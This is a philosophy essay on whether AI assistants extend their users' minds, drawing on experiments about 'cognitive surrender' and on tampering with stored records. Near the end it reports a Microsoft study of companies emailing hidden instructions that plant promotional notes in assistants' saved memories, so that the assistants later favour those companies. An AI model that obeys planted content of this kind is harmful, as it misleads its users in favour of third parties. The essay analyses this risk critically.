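Assistants meet the second condition. The user has to phrase a question and read the reply, which is slower than remembering but often quicker than finding a page in a thick notebook. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the experiments, one of the two researchers predicted that people will become more closely integrated with language models once they no longer need a phone or computer to reach them. Some systems also use retrieval augmentation, which means they look up relevant documents before composing a reply, much as Otto looks up an entry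 before answering a question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an argument by Clark, Smart and Clowes that this design converges with the extended mind thesis.

Otto's notebook is easy for him to reach and fairly hard for anyone else, who would have to get into his house. Information that its owner can reach from anywhere is usually stored where other people can reach it too. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, considers how an owner might protect it. Unfamiliar handwriting reveals an insertion in a diary, and altering a record written in a private code leaves signs. A password keeps strangers out of a phone, and copies on a web server survive if someone steals the phone. Parsell argues that with safeguards like these, the owner can trust the contents without thinking about it.

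These guards protect an assistant's user less well. Everything an assistant writes looks much the same, so nothing stands out the way unfamiliar handwriting would. A password stops a thief but not the provider, which has its own access. Keeping copies on a server protects the user against losing the record, but other people run that server.

Defenders of the extended mind often compare the mind's outside parts to a spider's web, which the biologist Richard Dawkins counted as part of the spider's phenotype even though it is outside the spider's body. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett connects this comparison with this kind of exposure, pointing out that Dawkins wrote far more about parasites, such as the cuckoo chick that gets a reed warbler to feed it. In England, reed warblers bring more food when they hear recordings of a cuckoo chick's begging calls, whatever is in the nest.

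Dawkins considered two ways in which one animal might control another's behaviour: through its senses, as the cuckoo does, or from inside its body, as some parasites do. Spurrett argues that if thinking extends into the world, there is a third way, through the part of the thinking that lies outside the body. For example, a cook may lay out half-prepared ingredients so that she has less to search for and plan. Somebody who rearranged them could change what she cooks without telling her anything false or touching her brain. A defender of the embedded view would reply that the new arrangement still has to reach her through her eyes, as the cuckoo's call reaches the warbler through its ears. That seems right on the embedded view, but it doesn't make the cook any safer, because she laid out the ingredients so that she would not have to think about their order again.

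### What a good record hides

The extension conditions don't require a tool to be accurate, but accuracy affects how much people check. As an assistant makes fewer mistakes, checking every answer becomes harder to justify, even for a careful user.

Suppose that an assistant's answer is wrong with probability *p*, that an unnoticed mistake wastes *L* minutes, and that a check takes *c* minutes and always catches the mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *c*. Say *c* is 2 and *L* is 60. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, skipping the check wastes six minutes on average, so the user should check. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, skipping the check wastes 36 seconds on average, so the user should not. Over a hundred answers, the first user catches about ten mistakes and misses none, while the second misses about one. The more reliable assistant leaves more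 mistakes unnoticed, although its user has behaved sensibly and saved a lot of time. Shaw and Nave similarly allow that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

But this calculation assumes that mistakes are accidents that could affect any answer. Someone who controlled the assistant's answers could leave ninety-nine of them alone and falsify the one that matters most. A long record of accuracy helps a user estimate how often the assistant errs by accident, but it reveals little about whether someone has now decided to mislead them. Similarly, years of correct entries give Otto no reason to think that nobody tampered with his notebook last night.

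A user could check only the answers that matter most. This is sensible, and it would catch a false name for Otto's doctor if Otto recognised the name as important. It works less well when many small answers add up to a large decision, or when the user learns only later which answer mattered.

### Accepting the answer

A user who endorses information automatically doesn't check it as it enters their thinking. Shaw and Nave tested how often people make that check, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

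The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything and typed their final answers themselves.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Another 238 people could use a chatbot that was set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles it was set to get right and 31.5 per cent of those it was set to get wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

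Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. Two further experiments tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, would change the pattern. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some participants received 20 cents for each right answer and entry in a $20 lottery, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

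| Condition | People with access to the chatbot | Solved without it | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no time limit | 238 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| No time limit | 257 | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| No pay or feedback | 212 | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Pay and feedback | 238 | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

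In the first row, the "solved without it" result comes from the separate group of 121 people. In the other rows, it comes from one puzzle that each participant did without the chatbot.

The last row is the best evidence here that people can check more. Pay and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Participants also followed more of the right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The same people received both pay and feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Feedback probably matters, since earlier research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Outside a laboratory, though, people seldom learn within seconds that an assistant has misled them. Even with pay and immediate feedback, participants followed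 more than half of the wrong answers.

People also differed a great deal in how likely they were to follow a wrong answer. In the laboratory experiment, the odds of doing so were about three and a half times as high for someone one standard deviation higher in trust in AI, and less than a quarter as high for someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, as measured by a two-minute test.

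The figure of 79.8 per cent probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of anyway, so some participants who "followed" it were probably agreeing with it. Anyone who followed a wrong answer got the puzzle wrong, so when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they can have solved at most 20.2 per cent of the puzzles. If they would have solved 45.8 per cent of these alone, like the group without the chatbot, its mistakes turned about 26 answers in every hundred from right to wrong, and about 54 would have been wrong anyway. That is a large effect for a few lines of text, though the true effect could be smaller if people mostly opened the chat when they were stuck.

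The figures also don't measure how much anyone thought. A participant who carefully worked through the chatbot's explanation and was fooled by it counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

The results are harder to apply to a question like Otto's. Nobody can work out a museum's address by thinking harder, so a user who wants to check it needs another source. But a false address lacks the intuitive pull of "10 cents", and someone who half remembers 53rd Street might hesitate at 51st. The puzzles were also unimportant to most participants, and a person choosing a medicine might take more care. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that a single session with one type of puzzle may not reflect everyday use, in which trust can grow or shrink over months.

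### Past endorsement and forgotten sources

The fourth condition, past conscious endorsement, is itself a defence, because it requires the user to have judged the information at least once. Only an assistant's stored notes that the user has approved can meet this condition, not its newly composed replies.

People can also forget whether they ever judged something for themselves. Keeping track of where information came from, which psychologists call *source monitoring*, lets people compare sources and discount unreliable ones, according to *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026). Source monitoring may work badly with chatbots. Adhikari cites experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overestimate their own knowledge, and suggests that generative AI could strengthen this effect because its prose resembles the user's own reasoning.

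If that is right, someone could sincerely say she had thought a question through when an assistant had supplied the answer. She would seem to meet the fourth condition without having done the thinking that makes it a defence. This is still a conjecture. Shaw and Nave also suspect that people may come to regard an AI system's reasoning as their own, but they measured how confident participants were, not whether they remembered where an answer came from.

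### Sterelny's vigilant users

If Kim Sterelny's objection about sabotage in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* (2004) is right, sensible users will stay on their guard with outside tools, and so won't trust them in the way the third condition requires. People mostly use their memory without guarding against it, so a tool they guard against does not work like memory.

Parsell sets out the evolutionary reasoning behind this. Predators hide and mimic harmless things, so an animal that relies on a single cue may be eaten. Members of one's own group deceive too. In one of Sterelny's examples, a young baboon sees an older one dig up a tuber and screams as if attacked. The young baboon's mother chases the older one away, and the young one gets the tuber. To see through tricks like this, an animal has to consider what others want and know. Humans depend on one another far more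 than baboons do, so Sterelny expects guards against deception to be central to human thinking. Parsell calls the result a "tension between reliability and endorsability". Users have to check outside information to keep it accurate, but it counts as part of their minds only if they accept it without checking.

People's behaviour with search engines partly supports Sterelny. In the 2000s, Clark himself thought that a phone with access to Google would fail the condition of automatic endorsement, and Parsell described comparing the first search result with other sites. A page of results encourages that comparison because it lists several sources. An assistant usually gives one answer, and Gutoreva and colleagues warn that AI systems can merge searching, filtering, combining and presenting information into a single step. Many people who replaced a search engine with an assistant may therefore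 have moved closer to automatic endorsement without deciding to be more trusting.

The experiments count against Sterelny's prediction, at least for people who chose to consult the chatbot. Sterelny could rightly reply that they should have been more careful, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But the third condition concerns whether people accept what a source delivers, not whether they are wise to. A man's false memory is still his memory even if he should have doubted it, and it would be odd to hold a notebook or an assistant to a stricter standard. The objection does hold for people who stay guarded, including the participants who hardly used the chatbot.

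This doesn't make the chatbot part of anyone's mind. The experiments did not measure how often people reject their own memories, so they can't show that participants trusted the chatbot as much as memory. Someone who defers to a good accountant might also accept four out of five wrong answers, but nobody concludes that the accountant is part of her client's mind. Rupert makes the same point with his telephone directory case. The results remove one reason for denying that an assistant can work like memory, but they don't affect the embedded view's other arguments.

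Parsell tries to defend the extended mind thesis differently, arguing that people can endorse information automatically and still stay guarded. The argument starts from the Wason selection task, a test of reasoning about "if" statements. People usually do badly at it, but they improve when the problem is about catching cheats. Some psychologists infer that the brain has a special system for detecting cheats. Parsell thinks it more likely that the brain works like a neural network in which everything it has learned affects every response. Guards against deception would then operate whenever they were relevant, without extra attention.

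In the laboratory experiment, people rejected 20.2 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones, so they could distinguish between them to some extent, possibly through deliberate thought. They still missed most of the errors. The defences people evolved against cheats may also be less useful with a chatbot, because it has no face to read and no obvious motive.

Parsell's last suggestion is that trust can replace checking. In a close relationship, such as a marriage, checking up on the other person can damage the relationship, so trust and reliance support each other. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI assistants. A wife has a reason not to verify what her husband tells her, because he may be hurt if he finds out. A user who verifies an assistant's answer loses a few minutes but doesn't risk that kind of harm.

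### Deciding what to let in

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that seeing this should change how people think about AI's threats as well as its promises. Adhikari reports that Clark also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits for deciding what to allow into one's thinking and what to keep out.

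This is a good answer to Sterelny if people decide in advance what to trust. Otto needn't doubt every entry as he reads it if he is careful about what he writes and who handles the notebook. Similarly, someone might decide to rely on an assistant for spelling and train times, but not for medical advice, and then stop thinking about the decision. The tension that Parsell describes would largely disappear, because she would do her checking when she made that decision and could then endorse the assistant's answers as she used it.

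If a user examines every answer, she will be safer, but she will no longer endorse the answers automatically, so by Clark's standard the assistant will stop being a candidate for part of her mind. She can therefore protect herself and still have the assistant as part of her mind only if she does most of the checking before she starts relying on it.

Deciding in advance to trust a source works better for a notebook than for an assistant. Otto's carefully written entries stay as he wrote them unless someone interferes. A person who chooses an assistant approves it before seeing its future answers, and the provider may change it in the meantime. Her decision to trust it has to rest on a judgement about the system and the company behind it, which most users are poorly placed to make.

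Occasionally testing the assistant on questions they can already answer might help users with this. The results for pay and feedback suggest that people get better at telling good answers from bad when they find out how they did. Shaw and Nave also suggest that assistants could display confidence scores or signs of uncertainty, though their experiments tested neither. Users could not rely on these signals if whoever controlled them intended to deceive.

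### Degrees of integration

The evidence fits better with a scale than with a yes-or-no test of whether an assistant meets each condition. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) follows theorists such as Richard Heersmink, who treat thinking as distributed between a person and the world to varying degrees. On this approach, a tool can complement the brain without having to do what a brain does. The layout of the Globe Theatre's stage, for example, helped actors remember an enormous number of parts.

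According to *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (Greenwood, 2015), Sterelny's later work also treats the differences between tools that support thinking as matters of degree. It places these tools in a three-dimensional space. The extended mind is one corner of that space, and is plausible for resources that are, among other things, highly reliable. This brings Sterelny and Clark closer than the original objection suggested. They can agree that a few tools come very close to memory and that most don't, while disagreeing about which group deserves more attention.

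Treating integration as a matter of degree also better accounts for how people use one assistant for many things. The taxi driver who follows her navigation app without question may dispute the same phone's answers about politics. It is more useful to ask how closely the phone is integrated into her route-finding than whether the whole phone is part of her mind.

However, closer integration doesn't always mean greater exposure. A locked diary that its owner trusts completely is closely integrated but hard for anyone else to alter. Anyone with permission can edit a shared online document that its readers trust just as much. Trust determines how much damage a false entry can do, and other people's access determines how likely one is. The likelihood and the potential damage are both high when a user fully trusts an assistant that its provider can change at will.

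Someone who holds this graded version of the extended view can say that interfering with a tool becomes more like interfering with its user as the tool and the user become more closely joined, with no exact point where one kind of interference becomes the other. Defenders of the embedded view can use the same scale, but they will take it to measure how much a person depends on something outside her mind.

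## Changing what an assistant stores for its user

Many AI assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. This stored content differs from generated content, which the assistant writes new for each reply. A stored note, like the address in Otto's notebook, can go months without affecting anything, and someone could change it in that time without the user knowing.

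In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe a malicious intruder who opens Otto's notebook while he sleeps and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd Street. According to them, the intruder seems to have immediately changed Otto's belief about where the museum is, even though he is still asleep.

### The tampering argument

Applied to an assistant, the reasoning goes like this:

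1. The stored record is part of the user's mind.
2. Its entries are therefore among the user's beliefs.
3. Changing a person's beliefs by a route that bypasses the person's judgement is tampering.
4. A secret edit to the record changes the user's beliefs by such a route.
5. So a secret edit to the record is tampering, even if the new entry is true.

The "therefore" in step 2 is not justified as it stands, because something can be part of a mind without being a belief. A mind contains wishes, half-remembered tunes and rejected ideas as well as beliefs. To count as a belief, an entry has to play the role of one, and the extension conditions test whether it does.

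Step 3 is close to a definition of tampering, so the dispute is over whether everything that fits the definition is wrong. Neither step 3 nor step 4 depends on whether the new entry is accurate, so the conclusion covers helpful corrections as well as lies. Douglas reaches a similar conclusion about the neuroscientist who installs only true beliefs.

### Carter's condition

In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, the philosopher J. Adam Carter gives a more exact version of the idea. Carter asks what could violate someone's freedom to have thoughts, as opposed to the freedom to express them, without injuring the brain. On Carter's account, either of two effects is sufficient for an event to violate a person's right not to have their thoughts manipulated. In acquisition manipulation, the event causes the person to acquire attitudes (beliefs, desires and the like) non-autonomously.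 In eradication manipulation, it non-autonomously removes attitudes that were otherwise autonomous.

Carter counts an acquired attitude as non-autonomous when it meets two tests borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Mele. The attitude must have arrived in a way that bypassed the person's relevant faculties, and the person must be unable to give it up, or at least weaken it, easily enough. Philosophers call an attitude that someone can't give up "unsheddable". For eradication, Carter requires only that the removal bypassed the person's faculties.

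Four imaginary cases illustrate the condition. In the first three, Otto has agreed to have a brain implant called the Memory-Pro. It lets him save calendar entries to an online store by thinking, and it retrieves them when he tries to recall them.

A software update adds national and bank holidays to Otto's store without his knowledge. Carter judges that fitting the implant did not violate a right but that the update did, because Otto acquired beliefs about holidays without using any of his faculties.

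A more ambitious update keeps adding items that algorithms choose from Otto's other devices, such as late opening hours at nearby shops and a new war documentary. The company gives him an impossibly short time to accept or refuse, and too little information to understand what he is accepting. He accepts in good faith and soon begins to lose track of which plans he stored himself. Otto's faculties played some part this time, but the update bypassed any suitable opportunity to use them, so Carter counts this as acquisition manipulation too. Carter does not count the personalised hologram advertisements in the television series *Almost Human*, because they press a message on passers-by without causing them to accept it.

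In the third case, the update instead deletes entries about cancelled plans and details that an algorithm classifies as unimportant, such as the weather on a day long past. The company does not properly explain how the algorithm selects entries. Carter calls this eradication manipulation because Otto has no explanation of what is being removed.

Finally, Otto replaces the Memory-Pro with a device that finds connections among his stored information and suggests them to him. He knows how it works, so whatever he acquires from it, he acquires autonomously. But its suggestions disrupt incubation, the process by which an answer sometimes comes to people after they set a problem aside. Carter says the device has blocked insights Otto would otherwise have had, and treats this as another form of eradication.

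If the extended view treats inner and outer memory alike, an unexplained deletion process can't be enough to violate Otto's rights. Brains also discard memories of old weather and cancelled plans by processes that hardly anyone could explain, and nobody thinks ordinary forgetting violates a right. The deletion case must be troubling because a company decided what Otto would lose without properly asking him.

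The idea is even harder to apply to the blocked insights, because Otto never had them. A friend who blurts out the answer to a crossword clue also prevents an insight, but few people would say she violated anyone's freedom of thought.

None of the four cases involves anyone trying to mislead Otto, so none would be manipulation on Noggle's account, which requires an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Carter uses "manipulation" for something closer to what Douglas calls mental interference.

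Carter uses implants because they make the cases clearer, and says that a smartphone could in principle be used to manipulate thought too. But with an implant, Otto does not have to look at anything, so his case also avoids what Chalmers considers the strongest objection to the extended mind, that perception and action mark the mind's boundaries. Anyone who applies the four verdicts to an assistant on a screen has to answer that objection first.

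### Could Otto delete the bank holidays?

The bank holidays clearly bypassed Otto's judgement, but Carter does not show that Otto was stuck with them. The Memory-Pro works much like an online calendar, and people often delete entries from those. If Otto could remove the holidays with another thought, his new beliefs are sheddable, and the update does not meet the condition for a violation of his rights. Carter points out that implanting a sheddable belief might still be a violation, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But then there must be some other reason to call this update a violation, and Carter does not give one.

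Otto can't delete something he doesn't know is there, and a defender could reply that this makes his belief unsheddable. But then every secret edit produces unsheddable beliefs for as long as it stays secret, and the second test adds almost nothing to the first. If ignorance doesn't make a belief unsheddable, hardly any edit to an assistant's notes would meet the second test, provided that users can open a list of the notes and delete them.

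Another version of the test sets a deadline. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) attributes this version to the philosopher McKenna. It counts an attitude as unsheddable if the person, deliberating normally, can neither eliminate nor weaken it by the time of action. It therefore matters when Otto comes across the entry. If he plans Monday's errands on Sunday evening, he has time to wonder why the bank would be closed, but he may not if the entry comes up as he is about to leave the house.

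The change may also be too small to matter. De Marco examines philosophers who think bypassing can make a person's later actions unfree, and reports that they seem to agree that a fairly insignificant change does not. A spike in blood sugar can influence a decision without engaging the person's judgement, but nobody concludes that the decision was unfree. How significant a change is might depend on how many attitudes it affects, how central they are to the person, and how easily the person can resist or revise them. A change involving only a few bank holidays is minor by all three measures.

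But a person can act freely and still be wronged by someone else. A man who lets himself into a stranger's house and leaves without touching anything has trespassed, though the owner is as free as before. Adding the holidays could similarly violate Otto's rights without making him less free. The violation would be very minor, and perhaps not a violation at all, since many people expect a calendar to include holidays. Carter accepts that the case would be different if Otto had arranged in advance for an update to add the holidays.

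### Whether an assistant's notes are beliefs

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, but users of an assistant often don't decide what it stores. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries in the saved memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The entries came from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT saved 96 per cent of the entries without a detectable request to remember or forget something. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the result much.

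This matters for step 2, which says that the entries are among the user's beliefs, if a belief has to meet the fourth extension condition, past conscious endorsement. Most of these users did not ask for the entries, but they may still have endorsed what the entries state. Dash and colleagues judged that 84 per cent of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. A woman who types that she is vegetarian has endorsed that claim, and the note exists because she typed it, so it arguably meets the condition. That is harder to show for one of the paper's examples, a note that the user fears failure, especially in big career decisions. She may have described her worries without ever reaching that conclusion about herself. About half of the entries contained some psychological information.

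If belief requires past endorsement, an entry planted by an outsider is not yet the user's belief, and step 4 fails for additions. The step still holds for deletions of entries that the user endorsed. An intruder who replaces "53rd" with "43rd" therefore takes a belief away from Otto without giving him a new one, which in Carter's terms is eradication without acquisition. Until Otto next reads the page, he has no belief about where the museum is, unless his brain holds one.

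In "Memento's Revenge", Clark leaves past endorsement off the list of conditions. Without it, a planted entry can become a belief as soon as someone writes it, but so can anything an assistant saves without being asked. Dash and colleagues found entries for 65 of the 80 users, with an average of about 30 each. If every unrequested entry were a new belief that had bypassed the user's judgement, an ordinary memory feature would constantly tamper with its users, even though nobody intended any harm.

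A defender can avoid this result by appealing to consent. Someone who knowingly leaves the memory feature on has agreed to notes drawn from her own conversations, but not to notes that a stranger wants her assistant to keep. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the wrong depend on consent as well as on bypassing, and the original argument doesn't mention consent.

Step 1, that the record is part of the user's mind, has its own problem, because Otto reads his notebook but an assistant's user may never look at the saved notes. The assistant uses them to compose its replies, and she sees only those. Two of the extension conditions require her to retrieve an entry and accept it, and she may never do either. The comparison with Otto works best when she asks for and gets back something she has stored, such as her dentist's name, and less well for notes about her tastes that only the assistant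 consults. Clark and Chalmers are more generous about such cases than many readers would be, suggesting that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals.

Gertler's *Overextending the mind?* (2007) rejects step 1 for the opposite reason. Gertler accepts the comparison between notebook and memory but denies that dispositional beliefs are mental states, wherever they are stored. On this view, the mind consists only of experiences and attitudes that the person has in mind at the time. Changing a sleeping man's belief about a museum, even by altering his brain, would then not be tampering with his mind, because the belief isn't part of his mind until he thinks of it. This view is consistent, but many people will find it harder to accept than the extended mind.

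### When bypassing is wrong

Bypassing someone's judgement can be objectionable even if it has good results. De Marco retells two examples by Mele. In one, Pat spends years turning himself from a mediocre father into a devoted one. In the other, Paul is content to be selfish until scientists implant Pat's values in him while he sleeps. When Paul reflects on his new values, he wholeheartedly approves of them. Both men take out a loan for a daughter's first year of college. De Marco says that Pat seems to decide freely and Paul does not. The two men now reason in the same way, so the difference has to lie in how they got their values.

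Paul's story supports step 5's claim that a good result does not excuse a secret edit. But the scientists changed Paul far more than an intruder changes Otto by altering one address. Mele's most recent condition for this kind of unfreedom applies only when bypassing suddenly and radically transforms a person's long-standing values. The edit leaves Otto's values unchanged, and he walks to 43rd Street as freely as he would have walked to 53rd.

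Otto is more like Judith, another of De Marco's examples. Manipulators give her a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane but leave the rest of her mind alone. If she has time to reflect, she can judge the desire by her own values and reject it. Otto can similarly check a suspicious entry against a map or other pages. He would be worse off if someone had rewritten the whole notebook consistently, because the other pages would then support the false entry. Step 3 treats planting one note in an assistant the same as replacing the user's entire record, although the first puts the user in Judith's position and the second puts the user closer to Paul's.

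Step 3 also implies that some people who have done nothing wrong have tampered with someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs could be partly in another person's head, and cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and had his wife Nell remember them for him. Suppose Nell realises she has been getting one man's name wrong. If her memory holds some of her husband's beliefs, she has just changed one of them without involving his judgement, so by step 3 she has tampered with his mind.

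Clowes and colleagues argue against a complete ban on covertly changing another person's extended mind. Two people might share part of an extended mind, and a ban would then prevent one of them from changing her own mind without telling the other. They raise a similar doubt about applying the ban to software, because people who rely on an app for facts expect the company to correct the app's mistakes.

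So step 3 needs an exception for changes that people have agreed to or reasonably expect. With that exception, the argument rules out only secret edits that break the terms on which a person relies on the record. It still rules out the intruder's secret corrections to Otto's notebook, because Otto relies on the notebook to contain what he wrote in it. It doesn't rule out Nell continuing to learn names, because John relies on Nell to do so.

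### Whether people notice

If the entry is a belief, a secret edit bypasses the user's judgement until the user next reads the record and has a chance to notice that something is wrong. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested how often people notice.

In the first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they copied the words onto paper and rated how confident they were that they had heard each one. Nobody interfered with the first three lists, but a researcher secretly added a word to the fourth while the students were counting.

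All 72 students copied out the extra word. They were on average 79 per cent confident that they had heard it when it was in the middle of the list, but only 46 per cent confident when it was at the top. The researchers then said that they might have added a word and asked which it was. Only 28 per cent of the students with a word added in the middle identified it, compared with 53 per cent of those with one added at the top. Guessing would have been right about 5 per cent of the time.

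Everyone copied the word, but they may not all have believed it. Nineteen students gave it a confidence of zero. Risko and colleagues suggest that some may have thought they were supposed to copy whatever was in the file, while others may have reasoned that a word they couldn't remember must have been on the list because the file contained it. The second group's reasoning is close to the "Otto 2-step", in which a person has beliefs about the record and draws conclusions from them. Clark denies that Otto does this, but some of these students may have.

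In a second experiment, 40 students used the altered file, did another counting task, and then had to say, without the file, which words had been on the final list. Sixty per cent said that the added word had been on it, so for most of the students the false entry had become a false memory. They recognised 66 per cent of the words that had been on the list and wrongly accepted 2.5 per cent of new words.

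These students had heard the real list about a minute earlier, which should have made the change easier to notice than a change to a note from last year. But most people care more about an appointment or an address than about one of 20 unrelated words, and might check it more carefully. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, found that people who thought an external store less reliable were less susceptible to manipulation of its contents. This supports Clark's suggestion that people can grow cautious about a record that others might alter, though such caution doesn't protect someone who has no reason to suspect anything.

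### Deception through a trusted record

Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote it. Defenders of the embedded view say the intruder exploits that trust by forging a message from Otto to himself, which deceives him when he reads it. This explains why the intrusion is wrong without having to decide whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. The experiments by Risko and colleagues fit this account well, because they found that using an altered record affected people's own memories. But they don't refute the extended view, which also predicts a change in the brain after reading. The two views disagree about what had happened before the person read the record, which a memory test can't measure.

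The embedded view can also explain why Otto might object to a true entry. If someone who knows that the museum has moved corrects the address by imitating Otto's handwriting, Otto will have the right address but will wrongly think that he once checked it himself. That mistake could matter if he later has to decide how far to trust the entry. A correction in red ink signed by a neighbour would not deceive him in this way.

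The extended view adds that Otto's mind changes at the moment of the edit. The table compares the views, assuming that Otto meets the other conditions for extension, that his brain doesn't hold the information separately, and that he is asleep throughout.

| What the intruder does overnight | Extended view without the endorsement condition | Extended view with it | Embedded view |
|---|---|---|---|
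| Adds an entry on a new subject | Otto gains a belief | No change to his beliefs | No change to his beliefs |
| Erases an entry | Otto loses a belief | Otto loses a belief | He loses access to information |
| Replaces the true address with a false one | A false belief replaces a true one | Otto loses a belief and gains none | No change to his beliefs |
| Replaces the address, then restores it before dawn | Otto has a false belief for a few hours | Otto loses a belief and may not regain it until he reads the page | No change to his beliefs |

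The last row separates the views most clearly, because Otto never reads anything false. On the embedded view, the intruder has handled Otto's property and perhaps tried to deceive him, but nothing has happened to Otto's mind. On the extended view without the endorsement condition, Otto was wrong about where the museum was for part of the night. With the condition, he had no belief about its location during that time, rather than a false one. Oddly, even the restored line may not count as Otto's belief until he accepts it again, because the intruder wrote it.

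If someone changes or erases an entry in Otto's notebook while he sleeps and restores it before he wakes, he may have a false belief, or none, for a few hours, but it is hard to see how that could harm him. Most people would say that a surgeon who alters a patient's memory and restores it before she wakes has wronged her, though much of that reaction may be to the surgery. Even setting the surgery aside, they could object that someone else had control over what she believed. Anyone who accepts that objection for the patient and thinks Otto's notebook is part of his mind should accept it for Otto too. Whether the law should treat the two cases alike is a separate question.

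### Planted notes in real assistants

Outsiders have already tried to change what assistants store for their users. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to plant promotional content in assistants' saved memories. The attempts came from 31 legitimate companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. Typically, a company wanted the assistant to remember it as a trusted source and favour it in later conversations.

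The report counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many users ended up with a planted note. The attempts' success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says its own assistant no longer responds to several of them as it once did. The report illustrates the danger with an invented finance director who asks an assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one because of a note planted weeks earlier, and the company commits millions to a contract.

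The tampering argument fits this case less well than it fits Otto's. Suppose the note is an instruction to treat a certain supplier as the best. The next day, the finance director might still never have heard of that supplier. The note affects what the assistant recommends, but the director doesn't look it up and accept it, as Otto does with an address. So the note is hard to count as the director's belief, even without the endorsement condition.

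On the extended view, one could instead argue that the companies tried to change *how* the director thinks. If comparing suppliers with the assistant is one process of thought, like turning the shapes in Tetris on the screen, a note that biases the comparison changes the workings of the director's mind. This is still tampering, which covers a mind's workings as well as its contents, but it needs a different argument from the numbered one. On the embedded view, the companies are like a salesman who slips a forged letter of recommendation into an adviser's files. This view fits Microsoft's description, in which the assistant treats the planted instructions as if they were the user's own preferences.

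As with the bank holidays, it is unclear whether these notes would pass Carter's test of unsheddability. Most assistants let users see and delete saved notes, but Microsoft says that people who suspected a problem would not know how to check or fix it. It gives instructions for both, and advises users to remove any memories "you don't remember creating". Dash and colleagues counted few entries that users had asked for, so this advice could cover most of what ChatGPT stores. It would be better to check whether a note matches anything the user has said, and a record of where each entry came from would be more useful than either test.

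## Suggestions that arrive while a person is thinking

A user can read the list of stored notes, but can't inspect a suggested sentence in advance because the assistant doesn't produce it until the user pauses. Suppose Inga is writing to her local newspaper about whether schools should use standardised tests. She types "Tests are" and stops to think. About a second later, the assistant suggests "the fairest way to compare pupils from different schools" in grey text after her cursor. That seems right to her, so she presses tab to add the words to her letter.

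The sentence is generated content, as are summaries, unprompted reminders and advice. Inga can't have endorsed the sentence in the past, so it fails the fourth extension condition. But it might still be a step in her thinking, like turning a shape in Tetris.

### Recalling, having an idea or being told

Some suggestions resemble recall. Clowes and colleagues imagine giving Otto an AI extender that anticipates what he needs to know. When he wants to visit the museum, its address appears in front of him. In one way this is closer to Inga's memory than the notebook was, because Otto no longer has to look anything up, but he also no longer decides when to look. In another of their examples, you give up takeaway meals to diet, but your extender works from your past behaviour and keeps showing you special offers and pictures of a favourite chicken dish. These reminders could all be accurate. Your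 memory can also tempt you, but a restaurant can't pay for those reminders as it could for the extender's.

A chatbot can also mix invented details into what it recalls about a user. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler describes "LLM-Otto", who asks a chatbot with access to his old conversations for his favourite places in New York. The list mixes real favourites with a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist, and he wanders around Manhattan looking for it. If the chatbot also generates a picture of him there, he may think he remembers visiting.

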